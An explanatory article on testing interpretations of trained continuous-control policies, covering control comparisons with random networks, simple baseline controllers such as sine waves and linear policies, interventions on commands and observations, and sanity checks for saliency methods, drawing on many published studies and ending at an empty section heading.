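Untrained networks can also favour actions at the limits, the opposite of the centred start that Andrychowicz and colleagues recommended. *Random Actions vs Random Policies* (Hanna, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) compared small random networks (two hidden layers of 10 units each) with controllers that drew actions uniformly at random and held each one for several steps. The random networks used commands at the limits more often. Peaks at both ends of a trained policy's action histogram may therefore have been there before training, and the only way to find out is to test an untrained network with the same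 initialisation.

### Five controls

Each control keeps some properties of the trained policy and removes others. If a control shows the same pattern as the trained policy, the properties it kept may be enough to explain that pattern.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The policy's own initial checkpoint | The pattern was already there when this run began |
| Fresh random weights, many seeds | The architecture and initialisation usually produce it |
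| Near-constant network | The body, the noise, the limits or the analysis produces it almost without feedback |
| Shuffled trained weights | The sizes of the trained weights produce it, whatever their arrangement |
| Random network rescaled to the trained action mean and variance | The centre and spread of the commands produce it |

The initial checkpoint is the closest match to the finished policy because the two differ only by training. But it is a single random initialisation, and it is available only if someone saved it. Its observation normaliser has seen almost no data, so the two networks can receive very different numbers for the same posture. Giving both networks the finished policy's normaliser isolates the effect of the weights.

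Drawing several sets of random weights shows how much untrained networks differ from one another. The weights must come from the same initialisation code as the trained policy's, including any scaling of the final layer. If that code multiplies the final layer by 0.01, the untrained networks are also nearly constant, so it is useful to add a version with a full-size final layer to test what happens with arbitrary feedback. The nearly constant networks only show what happens without feedback. Constant and clock-driven controllers remove the network altogether.

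*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, lists shuffling a layer's trained weights as one way to randomise a network. Training often makes some weights much larger than others, and shuffling keeps these sizes but destroys their arrangement. The shuffle has to move individual weights, because reordering whole hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes.

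The rescaled network is useful when training has changed the size of the commands a lot. For each actuator, its action mean is

μ′ = m + (μᵣ − mᵣ) · s / sᵣ

where μᵣ is the random network's output, mᵣ and sᵣ are its average and standard deviation over a set of observations, and m and s are the trained policy's. Suppose the trained action means average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 85% of them lie beyond the limits of ±1. If the random network's means are roughly bell-shaped, 54% of them lie beyond the limits after rescaling. The centre and spread alone would therefore give 54%, and only the rest needs an explanation such as a preference for full force.

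This control can't test a claim about the variance itself, since rescaling makes the variances equal. Raising a standard deviation from 0.008 to 1.5 also makes every gain almost 190 times larger, so the rescaled network may jerk the body around even though the original barely moved it.

### Running the comparison

The analyst fixes the measurement in advance, applies it in the same way to the trained policy and every control, and reports the trained result next to the full spread of control results. Suppose three components explain 88% of the variance in a trained policy's action means. If the figure for 19 fresh random networks ranges from 71% to 93%, 88% is no evidence of a learned synergy. If it ranges from 52% to 70%, the trained policy ranks first out of 20, which would happen one time in 20 if it were just another random draw.

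That result would still come from only one training run. With ten runs, a researcher can subtract the score of each run's initial checkpoint from the score of its finished policy and see whether training changes the measurement consistently.

The analysis has to repeat all of its choices for each control network. If a program picks the number of clusters that gives the best score, it must pick again for each control, because selecting the best of 19 options raises the score even for meaningless data. Sampling noise should be on for all networks or off for all of them.

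Some work on continuous control already compares trained networks with untrained ones. Cohan and colleagues included the random initial weights when they counted their networks' region crossings. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives simulated fruit flies randomly initialised control policies with the same inputs as the trained ones and evaluates both in the same way.

### When the untrained body falls over

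Using the same procedure for both networks can still give an unfair comparison if they are in different situations. A trained walker may stay up for 1,000 steps, while an untrained one falls after 30. The untrained network's log then records a fall, so the two logs differ both because the networks differ and because walking differs from falling.

Hanna and colleagues collected movement data from a simulated 20-joint arm, using either random networks or random actions to control it. An episode ended as soon as the arm hit a wall or itself, and the random networks' extreme commands made this happen sooner. The researchers then trained models on each kind of data to predict the arm's movements. With five episodes of data, the average error over 250 steps was 16.3 for random networks and 1.1 for random actions. With ten episodes, it was 1.0 and 1.1. The large gap at five episodes apparently arose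 because the random networks' episodes ended early and produced too little data, not because their commands were less informative in a lasting way.

A researcher can fix this by collecting observations from several policies, feeding the same observations to every network and comparing the outputs, as He and colleagues did with their dog policies. The observations should come from the controls as well as the trained policy, and it helps to report results for the two sources separately.

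Rhythmic actions are a much weaker sign of learning when every network is given the same recorded states. If those observations repeat every ten steps, the action means of any policy without memory do too, including those of a random network. A spectrum of the random network's outputs would therefore have peaks at the stride frequency and its multiples. Clustering only the body's states, as the March study of HalfCheetah did, would give every network identical phases, because the calculation doesn't use the actions.

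A random network may output a rhythm when it receives recordings of a running cheetah, but it probably can't make the cheetah run. Tests on shared states therefore can't replace runs in which each network controls the body. The shared-state test compares how the networks respond to the same situations, and the separate runs compare what they make the body do. To compare the runs more fairly, a researcher can start all networks from the same postures and analyse only the steps before the first fall.

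### Lessons from image and language models

Researchers who study image classifiers adopted similar controls earlier. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most when a network classified an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly reassigned labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, and compared the maps with those from normal training.

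Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked convincing mainly because they traced the edges in the image, which an edge detector can do without training.

After randomisation, integrated gradients, the method Yu and colleagues used to rank a four-legged robot's sensors, gave attributions of similar size to the original ones but with unrelated signs. The method multiplies gradients by changes in the inputs, so large changes tend to dominate. If two inputs change by 3 and 0.1, gradients of 0.4 and −0.9 give attributions of 1.2 and −0.09, while gradients of −0.7 and 0.5 give −2.1 and 0.05. The first input ranks higher by size both times. Yu and colleagues' ranking might therefore partly reflect which sensor readings vary most, and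 running their analysis on untrained networks would show how much.

Later studies disputed how much the randomisation test proves. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise passes it easily, because a random map never resembles the previous one. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the classification, guided backpropagation also did better than plain gradients. Randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers ignore part of the image, a correct map should mark that part as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. Similarly, a policy with a random final layer still has trained hidden layers, so its results shouldn't count as those of an untrained network.

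The outcome can also depend on the task and on how the researcher randomises the weights. In tasks built for *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the correct label depended on only one of several objects in the image, and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomised weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. An attribution can then change because the randomised network is less smooth rather than because it lacks what the trained network learned. The same could happen with a controller whose random weights are much larger than those it would normally start with.

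In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models with versions that had random weights, using models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model described what each feature responds to, and a score measured how well the description predicted the feature's activity. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that received random noise instead of consistent word representations scored near chance, so the score could detect some failures.

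Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the initial weights did. They suspect that the overall size of the weights is responsible. If they had used only the initial checkpoint for comparison, they might have credited training with differences that came from weight size. A trained controller therefore also needs to be compared with random networks whose weights have the same mean and variance as its own.

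The models did differ on another measure: features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while features of the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that the autoencoders have found something learned. The scores of trained and random models also don't always overlap. Random versions of the smaller models in their study scored relatively low, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess games found clear differences between trained and random weights.

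Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. When the researchers edited features to change what the model represented, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the true features. Researchers could test a surrogate model of a controller in the same way. If a surrogate built on randomly chosen combinations of the observations reaches nearly the same R² as one built on "torso pitch" and "front thigh angle", the good fit is no evidence that the policy uses those two quantities.

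## How much of the behaviour can a very simple controller reproduce?

Suppose the cart starts at rest at x = 0.5 and its task is to swing back and forth between x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. The controller u = −x does this by making the cart move like a weight on a spring. The controller u = −0.5 cos t does it too, although it uses only the time, not observations. In both cases the cart's position is 0.5 cos t, so the commands, returns and action histograms are identical. Someone with only these recordings could not tell whether the controller reacts to the cart's position.

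The two controllers would respond differently to a push. If the push adds 0.1 to the cart's velocity as it turns round at x = 0.5, the first controller lets the cart swing slightly wider, out to about 0.51. Under the second, the cart drifts another 0.1 off course in every time unit, reaching 6 units after 60 time units.

Untrained networks show which patterns exist before training, while simple controllers test whether a high return or a certain gait requires a certain strategy. If a controller that can't implement the strategy achieves the same return or gait, that result is not evidence that the trained policy uses the strategy. The policy may still use it, but showing this requires other evidence.

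If the simple controller does worse, the result is less informative, because the strategy might be necessary or the search might have missed good settings for the controller.

| Controller | What it lacks | Claim that a match undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Constant command | any change over time | Success needs active movement |
| Random commands | any organisation | Success needs coordinated movement |
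| Sine wave for each joint | any response to observations | Success needs feedback |
| Linear map from observations | gains that vary with the situation | Success needs different rules for different phases |
| Network with guessed weights | gradual training | Success needs gradual learning |

### What standing still earns

Many standard tasks reward a controller for keeping the body upright, so a body that goes nowhere can get a respectable return. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium collection of simulated tasks, lists a default survival reward of 1 per step for the one-legged Hopper and a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode therefore gets 1,000. Walker2D has the same survival reward per step. Humanoid's is 5 per step (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*).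 A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps gets 5,000, minus a small penalty for the commands that keep it upright.

Forward movement can account for only a small share of a controller's reward. The older Gym Library documentation defines Hopper's forward reward as the distance covered in a step divided by the step's duration, 0.008 seconds, or 125 points per metre. The hopper that Ahmed and colleagues controlled with a short program moved 1.46 metres, so only about 183 of its 1,155 points came from moving forward. Their Walker2D program earned 1,389 points, including 390 for moving 3.12 metres. Their humanoid collected 512 points of survival reward, so it stayed up for only about 102 steps.

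A constant command may not earn these amounts, because a hopper or a humanoid has to balance. The four-legged Ant is easier to keep up. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, the researcher Adam Gleave explains that an ant stays up under a roughly constant torque. Ant also gives a reward of 1 per step, so the return of 1,004 that Ahmed and colleagues report for their Ant program is not evidence that the ant walks.

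Survival rewards also affect which controllers training finds. When Mania and colleagues included them, their search found controllers that stood still for the whole episode. They therefore subtracted the survival reward during training and restored it for evaluation.

Random commands are a common baseline, but a weak one on these tasks. They usually make a hopper fall early, so a policy can score much higher just by standing.

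### One sine wave per joint

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how far a body can get with a fixed rhythm. Each joint has a target angle

q(t) = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

where a sets the size of the swing, b its centre and φ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds. Nothing in the formula depends on the body's state, so a program could compute every target before the episode starts.

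A search algorithm adjusted these numbers, about a dozen per body, using only each episode's total return. Raffin and colleagues compared the result with several reinforcement learning algorithms, each trained for one million steps with ten random seeds. The table gives average returns.

| Body | Sine waves | Sine waves, three times the budget | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 240 |
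| Walker2D | 1,508 | 2,500 | 3,192 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 10,538 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 4,514 |

The entire strategy for Swimmer, a simulated swimming body with two joints, is to move both joints at 0.62 Hz, with the second 5% of a cycle behind the first. The delay is essential. When Raffin and colleagues removed it and searched again, the return was −82. HalfCheetah was far less sensitive to timing. It still earned 2,221 with all joints moving either in step or exactly opposed, and a single speed for the whole cycle, so a return at that level doesn't require precise timing between the joints.

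The sine-wave results suggest that moving forward at a moderate speed doesn't require feedback about the body's posture. HalfCheetah gives no reward for survival, so the sine waves' 4,003 points reflect real running. Ahmed and colleagues' HalfCheetah program earned about the same, so its return is not evidence that it relies on the body's current state rather than on a fixed rhythm.

The result for Hopper is weaker than it looks. Researchers often compare controllers with a normalised score:

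(policy's return − baseline's return) / (reference's return − baseline's return)

Raffin and colleagues used random commands as the baseline and the sine waves as the reference, so a score of 1 means "as good as the sine waves". If SAC is the reference instead, the sine waves score 31% on Hopper with a baseline of zero. With standing still as the baseline, they score 8%, because they gain 241 points over standing still and SAC gains 3,039. Tripling their budget raises that score to 35%.

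Different behaviours can also earn the same score. A hopper that stays up for the whole episode but moves forward only 1.9 metres earns about 1,240 points. One that hops at 2 metres per second earns about 3 points per step, so it reaches the same total if it falls after 413 steps. DDPG averaged 1,240 on Hopper, almost exactly the same as the sine waves, but the two controllers may have moved quite differently. Reporting the distance and episode length along with the return would show whether they did.

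Raffin and colleagues' system isn't entirely free of feedback. The sine waves give target angles, but these simulated bodies need torques, so a standard joint controller converts one into the other:

torque = k₁ · (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ · joint velocity

This controller reads the joints' angles and velocities, so the experiment shows that the body can move without feedback about its balance, height or speed. It doesn't show that the body can move without feedback from the joints. Raffin and colleagues treat the joint controller as part of the environment, as on many real robots. They note that the resulting torques look periodic, so more sine waves might replace the controller, but they didn't test this.

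Simulating a failure of the first sensor, by adding noise or by fixing its reading at zero or a large constant, quickly lowered SAC's performance but didn't affect the sine waves. When trained with noise on that sensor, SAC learned to ignore the reading and performed much better when the sensor failed. So a policy can have a large gain on an input that the task doesn't require. Random pushes did impair the sine waves, which can't correct for a disturbance or get up after a fall.

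On a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints, the sine waves were faster than SAC. SAC averaged 0.81 metres per second in simulation and the sine waves 0.55, but on the robot their speeds fell to 0.04 and 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulator, so its higher simulated return was partly an artefact of the simulator.

When a simple controller fails, it is hard to tell whether the controller is too limited or the search missed good parameters. On Walker2D, the version with one speed and no timing differences earned a return of 1,484, while the version with adjustable timing earned only 1,140. The second version can reproduce the first exactly by setting all its timing differences to zero, so its lower return must come from the search.

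### One gain matrix for every situation

A linear policy multiplies the observation by one gain matrix, and usually adds a constant, to get its commands. For HalfCheetah, the matrix has 6 × 17 = 102 entries. The gains are the same whether a foot is on the ground or in the air, so apart from the effect of the torque limits, the policy can't use different rules for landing and take-off.

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies with a method closely related to TRPO. They also trained a slightly richer type, which passes the observations through a layer of random features before the linear map. Each feature is the sine of a randomly weighted sum of observations, and training adjusts only the linear map.

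Mania and colleagues found linear policies without computing any gradients. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), starts with every gain at zero. In each round, it draws random matrices δ and runs the body twice for each one, with the gains M + νδ and M − νδ, where ν is a small number. It then updates the gains:

M ← M + (α / bσ) · Σ (r⁺ − r⁻) δ

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the two returns, α is the step size, b is the number of matrices in the sum, and σ is the standard deviation of the returns. The gains move towards whichever side of each pair had the higher return. Some versions keep only the most successful pairs.

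| Body | Linear (Rajeswaran and colleagues) | Linear (Mania and colleagues) | Random features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,909 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,722 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2D | 5,234 | 11,389 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,146 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 11,600 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The figures for neural networks are TRPO results that Rajeswaran and colleagues took from the OpenAI Gym website. Mania and colleagues' figures are the best over all their settings and three random seeds, so they show what a linear policy can achieve rather than what a typical run produces.

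These results undermine the claim that such returns require a trained hidden layer or different rules for different phases. A cheetah running under a single gain matrix could even show phases like those Yasui and colleagues found for a TD3 policy. But linear policies don't undermine claims about feedback, because they respond to their observations at every step.

In Rajeswaran and colleagues' comparison, the linear policy scored 6,440 on Humanoid and the network scored 6,482, but these returns are also less impressive after subtracting the 5,000 points for standing still. Rajeswaran and colleagues measured training speed by the number of episodes needed to reach 5,280, only 280 points more than standing still earns, though they checked visually that policies at this level moved well. Mania and colleagues considered such thresholds meaningless for locomotion and used 6,000 instead.

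Linear policies fell behind on some tasks. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, ARS had reached 5,024, compared with about 11,500 for SAC. The TD3 policy that Yasui and colleagues analysed earned about 9,668, well above the best linear result. The gap may mean that the task needs gains that vary with the situation, but the search may also have missed better linear policies. On Walker2D, for instance, ARS averaged only 444 after a million steps in Raffin and colleagues' experiment, whereas Mania and colleagues' best linear policy earned 11,389 with longer training and tuned settings.

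Mania and colleagues also repeated their search with 100 random seeds per task. For each body except Walker2D, about 70% of the runs succeeded. For Walker2D, only 20% did. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and others moved in a swirl, so the same reward, type of policy and search method can produce very different gaits.

A high return on the standard tasks is also weak evidence that a policy can recover from a disturbance. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their walkers, which always started upright, fell after small pushes and couldn't get up. When some training episodes began with the walker on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than the others. A policy with 500 random features did best, followed by the neural network. The walkers therefore didn't need a trained hidden layer to learn to get up,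 but they did need training episodes that started on the ground.

### Guessing the weights

Random weight guessing involves no gradual training. A program draws a complete set of weights at random, runs the controller for a few episodes and records the return. It repeats this with new weights, then keeps the best controller. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) uses this procedure to examine benchmark tasks.

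Random guessing works well for the cart. If we draw both gains of the controller u = k₁x + k₂v at random, with positive and negative values equally likely, both gains are negative in a quarter of the draws, and every such controller brings the cart to rest at its target. A successful cart controller is therefore no evidence that braking emerged gradually during training.

If a fraction p of guesses succeed, the chance of at least one success in N guesses is

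1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a random network has a 0.001 probability of solving the task, a single one will almost certainly fail, but a set of 3,000 will include a success 95% of the time. Testing one untrained network therefore shows what random weights typically do, while taking the best of 3,000 shows how easily selection alone can solve the task.

A controller selected for its high return can also have been lucky. If 3,000 controllers were equally good and their returns varied randomly along a bell curve, the highest return would still be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. A fair comparison therefore requires running the selected controller again on new episodes.

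Random guessing rarely works when many weights have to be right together. If success required the correct sign for 20 gains, only about one guess in a million would work. Failure suggests that good controllers are rare among random ones, but it doesn't show what a trained controller does differently. If guessing succeeds, the chosen network may still follow a good strategy, such as braking in proportion to speed. That success undermines only the claim that gradual learning was needed to find the strategy.

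### An opponent that wins lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, found that a policy can win often without being good at the game. They used games between simulated humanoids whose policies had already trained against each other for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by preventing it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and used PPO to train a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, with a reward that depended only on the result of the game.

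The new blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the original. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner then fell over without any contact between them. In a penalty shoot-out, a goalkeeper trained in the same way also won from the ground.

In sumo, a player who falls loses, so the new opponent knelt in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling opponent won 62% and 45% of its games, a smaller share than the best ordinary opponents won.

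To test whether these wins only showed that the victims fail against anyone who behaves strangely, Gleave and colleagues used one opponent that exerted no force and another that took random actions. Both won less than 1% of games in the blocking and sumo tasks, so neither inactivity nor unfamiliar movement was enough to win there. But they won 30% to 50% of games in the shoot-out, so some of the trained goalkeeper's success may not have required training. Gleave told Filan that the random opponent looked much like the trained one, so watching their movements would not have revealed the difference.

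Another possible explanation was that the blocker physically obstructed the runner. To test this, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, replacing those readings with fixed values from a typical start and leaving everything else unchanged. The runner, which had lost 86% of its games against the new blocker, now won 99%. The same change made the runner worse against the original blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The new blocker therefore won through its effect on the runner's observations, not by obstructing it.

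The trained opponents pushed the activity inside the victims' networks far outside its usual range, but random opponents pushed it almost as far and rarely won at blocking or sumo. Unusual activity alone therefore doesn't explain the runner's falls.

Training the runner further against the new blocker reduced that blocker's win rate to about 10%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found another blocker that won at least as often as the first. It also lay on the ground but, unlike the first, won by tripping the runner.

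None of these comparisons shows whether the first blocker responds to what the runner does. It might adjust its limbs as the runner approaches, or it might win by falling into the same effective posture every time. The opponent that exerted no force doesn't rule out the second possibility, because it may not have landed in that posture. A better control would replay the blocker's commands from a game it won, against a runner that starts slightly differently. If the replay won as often as the blocker does, the win rate would be no evidence that the blocker needs feedback.

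## How can one test whether an output pattern produces the behaviour?

Suppose the cart follows u = −x − 2.5v, and a recording begins at x = 1 with the cart moving left at speed 0.5. As the cart approaches the target, its velocity is always −0.5x. The command therefore equals 0.25x, which looks like a push away from the target, as in the earlier example of a misleading surrogate. It also equals −0.5v, which looks like braking that ignores position. All three rules fit every recorded command exactly.

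Controlling the cart with each rule from the same start doesn't distinguish the rules either, because all three move it along the path x(t) = e^(−t/2) and get the same return. More recordings of slow approaches wouldn't help, because position and velocity always change together in them. The rules' outputs differ only when position and velocity don't change together in this way.

| Situation | −x − 2.5v | 0.25x | −0.5v |
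|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded approach (x = 1, v = −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cart starts at rest at x = 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Recorded approach, but a push changes v to −0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Recorded approach, but the position sensor reads 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

When two observations always change together, a recording can show their combined effect on the command but not how much each contributes. Many of a walking body's observations change together because a steady gait repeats the same combinations of joint angles, speeds and foot contacts. To find out which observations matter, a researcher has to intervene by changing one part of the system while leaving the rest alone.

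### Changing the commands

A simple intervention holds one actuator at its average command and lets the policy control the others. The average is better than zero because the constant part of a command may support the body's weight. If a knee's command averages 0.4 and varies by 0.1, setting it to zero could make the body collapse even if the variation doesn't matter. In one test on a legged robot, *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) similarly removes the policy's adjustments to the ground forces but keeps a constant vertical force of 125 newtons on each standing leg.

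If the body still walks normally when one actuator's output is held constant, the gait doesn't depend on varying that output. If the body falls, the variation probably mattered, but the test doesn't show whether this was because of its timing or its response to observations.

The legged-robot study held each group of actions at its neutral value throughout training, so the remaining actions could adapt. This tests whether the task requires those actions, not whether a normally trained policy depends on them.

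A broader test replaces the action mean at every step with its average over the trip and keeps the sampling noise. The cart's commands average zero over a trip from rest at x = 1, so under this test the cart would never leave. This shows that the commands have to change over time, but they could do so by following a fixed schedule. To test for feedback, a researcher can replay the recorded commands from a slightly different start. If the cart starts at x = 1.1 and receives the commands recorded from x = 1, it stops at x = 0.1, whereas the original controller would bring it to zero.

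Delaying the commands also distinguishes feedback from timing. If every command arrives one time unit late, a cart driven by the clock makes the same trip one time unit later. The feedback controller can tolerate a delay of only up to about 0.56 time units. With a longer delay, the cart keeps swinging past the target because the controller responds to where the cart used to be.

Testing whether rapid flicker in the commands matters is harder when the behaviour is sensitive to delay. Averaging the last three commands removes much of the flicker, but it also delays the slow part of the signal by one command. If the body then falls, either the lost flicker or the delay could be responsible. A second run with a one-command delay and no averaging would show how much the delay contributes. Shuffling commands within a short window also adds delay, because the program must store several commands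 before it can reorder them.

### Changing one observation

Altering a sensor reading without moving the body tests how the controller responds to that sensor. If the cart's position reading is always 0.5 too high, the controller u = −x − 2.5v brings the cart to rest at x = −0.5, where the reading is zero. A controller that used only velocity would stop the cart in the same place whether or not the position reading was altered.

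Replacing a reading with its average removes its variation. Substituting readings from another episode keeps their usual range and pattern over time but breaks their link to the other observations. Adding a small constant error shows the direction and size of the policy's response.

All of these can produce combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, such as a foot sensor that reports ground contact while the body is high in the air. A fall may then be caused by the contradiction rather than by the way the policy normally uses the sensor. A lack of change is also ambiguous, because the policy may not use the reading or may get the same information from another input. The test that hid an opponent from a simulated runner was unusually clear because the runner did better without the readings, and unfamiliar inputs would hardly explain an improvement.

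### Imitators that copy the wrong signal

A controller that learns from recorded actions can make the same mistake as someone who reads the cart's log. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on.

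De Haan and colleagues produced this failure deliberately by giving imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input. Their tasks included Hopper, driving a car up a hill (MountainCar) and three Atari games. A second group of imitators had the same architecture and demonstrations but no usable information about the previous action. Both groups predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When the imitators controlled the task themselves, the group with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other group, or never did. In Pong, the group with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

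A driving study cited in the same paper compared a network that received the car's past positions with one that didn't. The network with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (scoring 0.834 compared with 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, although collision counts varied a lot.

De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem by testing which inputs the controller should use. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and fitted a linear model of how much each input added to the return. Hopper had 14 inputs, which gives 16,384 subsets, but tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes. The method requires each input to represent one thing. When they mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation, the return after 30 test episodes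 fell from −137 to −145. When they used 20 questions to the expert instead of test episodes, the same mixing lowered the return from −140 to −165.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these experiments used simplified tasks with the misleading input added by hand. It argues that the previous action is a common source of the problem when imitators receive past observations.

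A policy trained by reinforcement learning is less exposed to this failure because its training includes the consequences of its own actions, but a surrogate model fitted to its log lacks that protection. For example, the boosted trees that Acero and Li fitted to walking policies relied heavily on a previous command, and a researcher can't tell from good predictions alone whether the policies did too. The original policy can be queried as often as needed, so a researcher can change the previous command, keep every other input fixed, and see whether the policy's next action changes.

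Changing where episodes start can help even without such questions. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* to find observations that accompany an expert's actions without influencing them. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards an observation that influences the expert, and demonstrated the method on a cart with a pole and a simulated reaching arm. For the cart on a line, choosing the starting position and velocity independently would be enough, since a linear fit to the first commands would recover the gains −1 and −2.5.

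### Explanations that fail when the game changes

Explanations based on saliency maps need similar tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing networks from 11 papers that used such maps. Forty proposed an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues recommend that claims based on saliency maps name the salient objects, what the network has learned about them, and the behaviour that results. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap in the bricks, and people infer that the network has learned to aim at such "tunnels". If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks, the highlight became weaker on one side and stronger on the other,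 so the saliency depended on location as well as on the tunnel. This undermines the evidence for aiming but doesn't rule it out, because the test compared saliency maps and didn't measure where the paddle sent the ball.

Another test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it from time to time or replaced it with random numbers, and ran 50 samples of each. The saliency maps stayed similar, but the networks' performance fell by different amounts, and the resets and random numbers were particularly harmful. The score display clearly affected play, but changes in saliency were a poor guide to how, since their correlation with changes in reward was only between 0.04 and 0.27.

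The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. For one enemy, saliency and distance correlated at −0.28 in ordinary play, which fits the claim. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.03.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish changes to the image from changes to the game. Blurring some pixels may produce an image that the game could never display, while moving the bricks within the game keeps everything else consistent. They also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than intended. For example, moving a player also changes its distance from every enemy. In continuous control, placing a body in a new posture can also alter its balance, foot contacts and joint speeds.

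### Searching for revealing starting states

Researchers who have no competing rules to test can search for starting states in which a policy behaves in varied ways. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search of this kind called REACT. It runs the policy from a set of starting states, favours those whose episodes differ most from the others, and combines and alters these states to make new candidates. An episode can differ in its path, the variety of positions it visits, or the probability that the policy assigns to its actions.

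In one test, a simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a target. The gripper always started in the same place during training, but the search varied its starting position. The researchers scored each set of ten episodes by how far the returns deviated from their average. They call this score "fidelity", but it measures how much the returns vary, and a high score doesn't mean that the episodes are typical of the policy.

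| SAC training steps | Random starts | REACT | Search for the score itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | about 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 150,000 | 0.17 | about 0.17 | 0.25 |

REACT was most useful for the least trained policy. The fully trained policy reached the target from almost anywhere, so its return varied little. Its REACT episodes still covered more of the space than the others, which may reveal differences in movement that the score doesn't measure.

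The usual starting state can be the least informative. Altmann and colleagues trained a policy in a grid world from a single start. It reached its goal from there but stood still from some other squares, and random starts didn't always reveal this. Searching for starts that reveal such failures is good for finding hypotheses, but it selects extreme cases. A researcher needs new starts that the search didn't select to measure how common a behaviour is or test whether a rule predicts it.

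A push in the middle of an episode also creates an unusual state. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, pushed a simulated four-legged robot while it walked at 2 metres per second. The activity in its controller's memory follows a regular cycle during walking. After the push, the activity returned to that cycle within one or two strides, and the researchers conclude that the cycle is stable. The data came from one robot and one push. The robot also regained its balance, so its observations may have brought the memory back to the cycle. Disturbing the memory while feeding the controller observations from normal walking would show how much of the recovery comes from the controller itself.

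### When a failure isn't evidence

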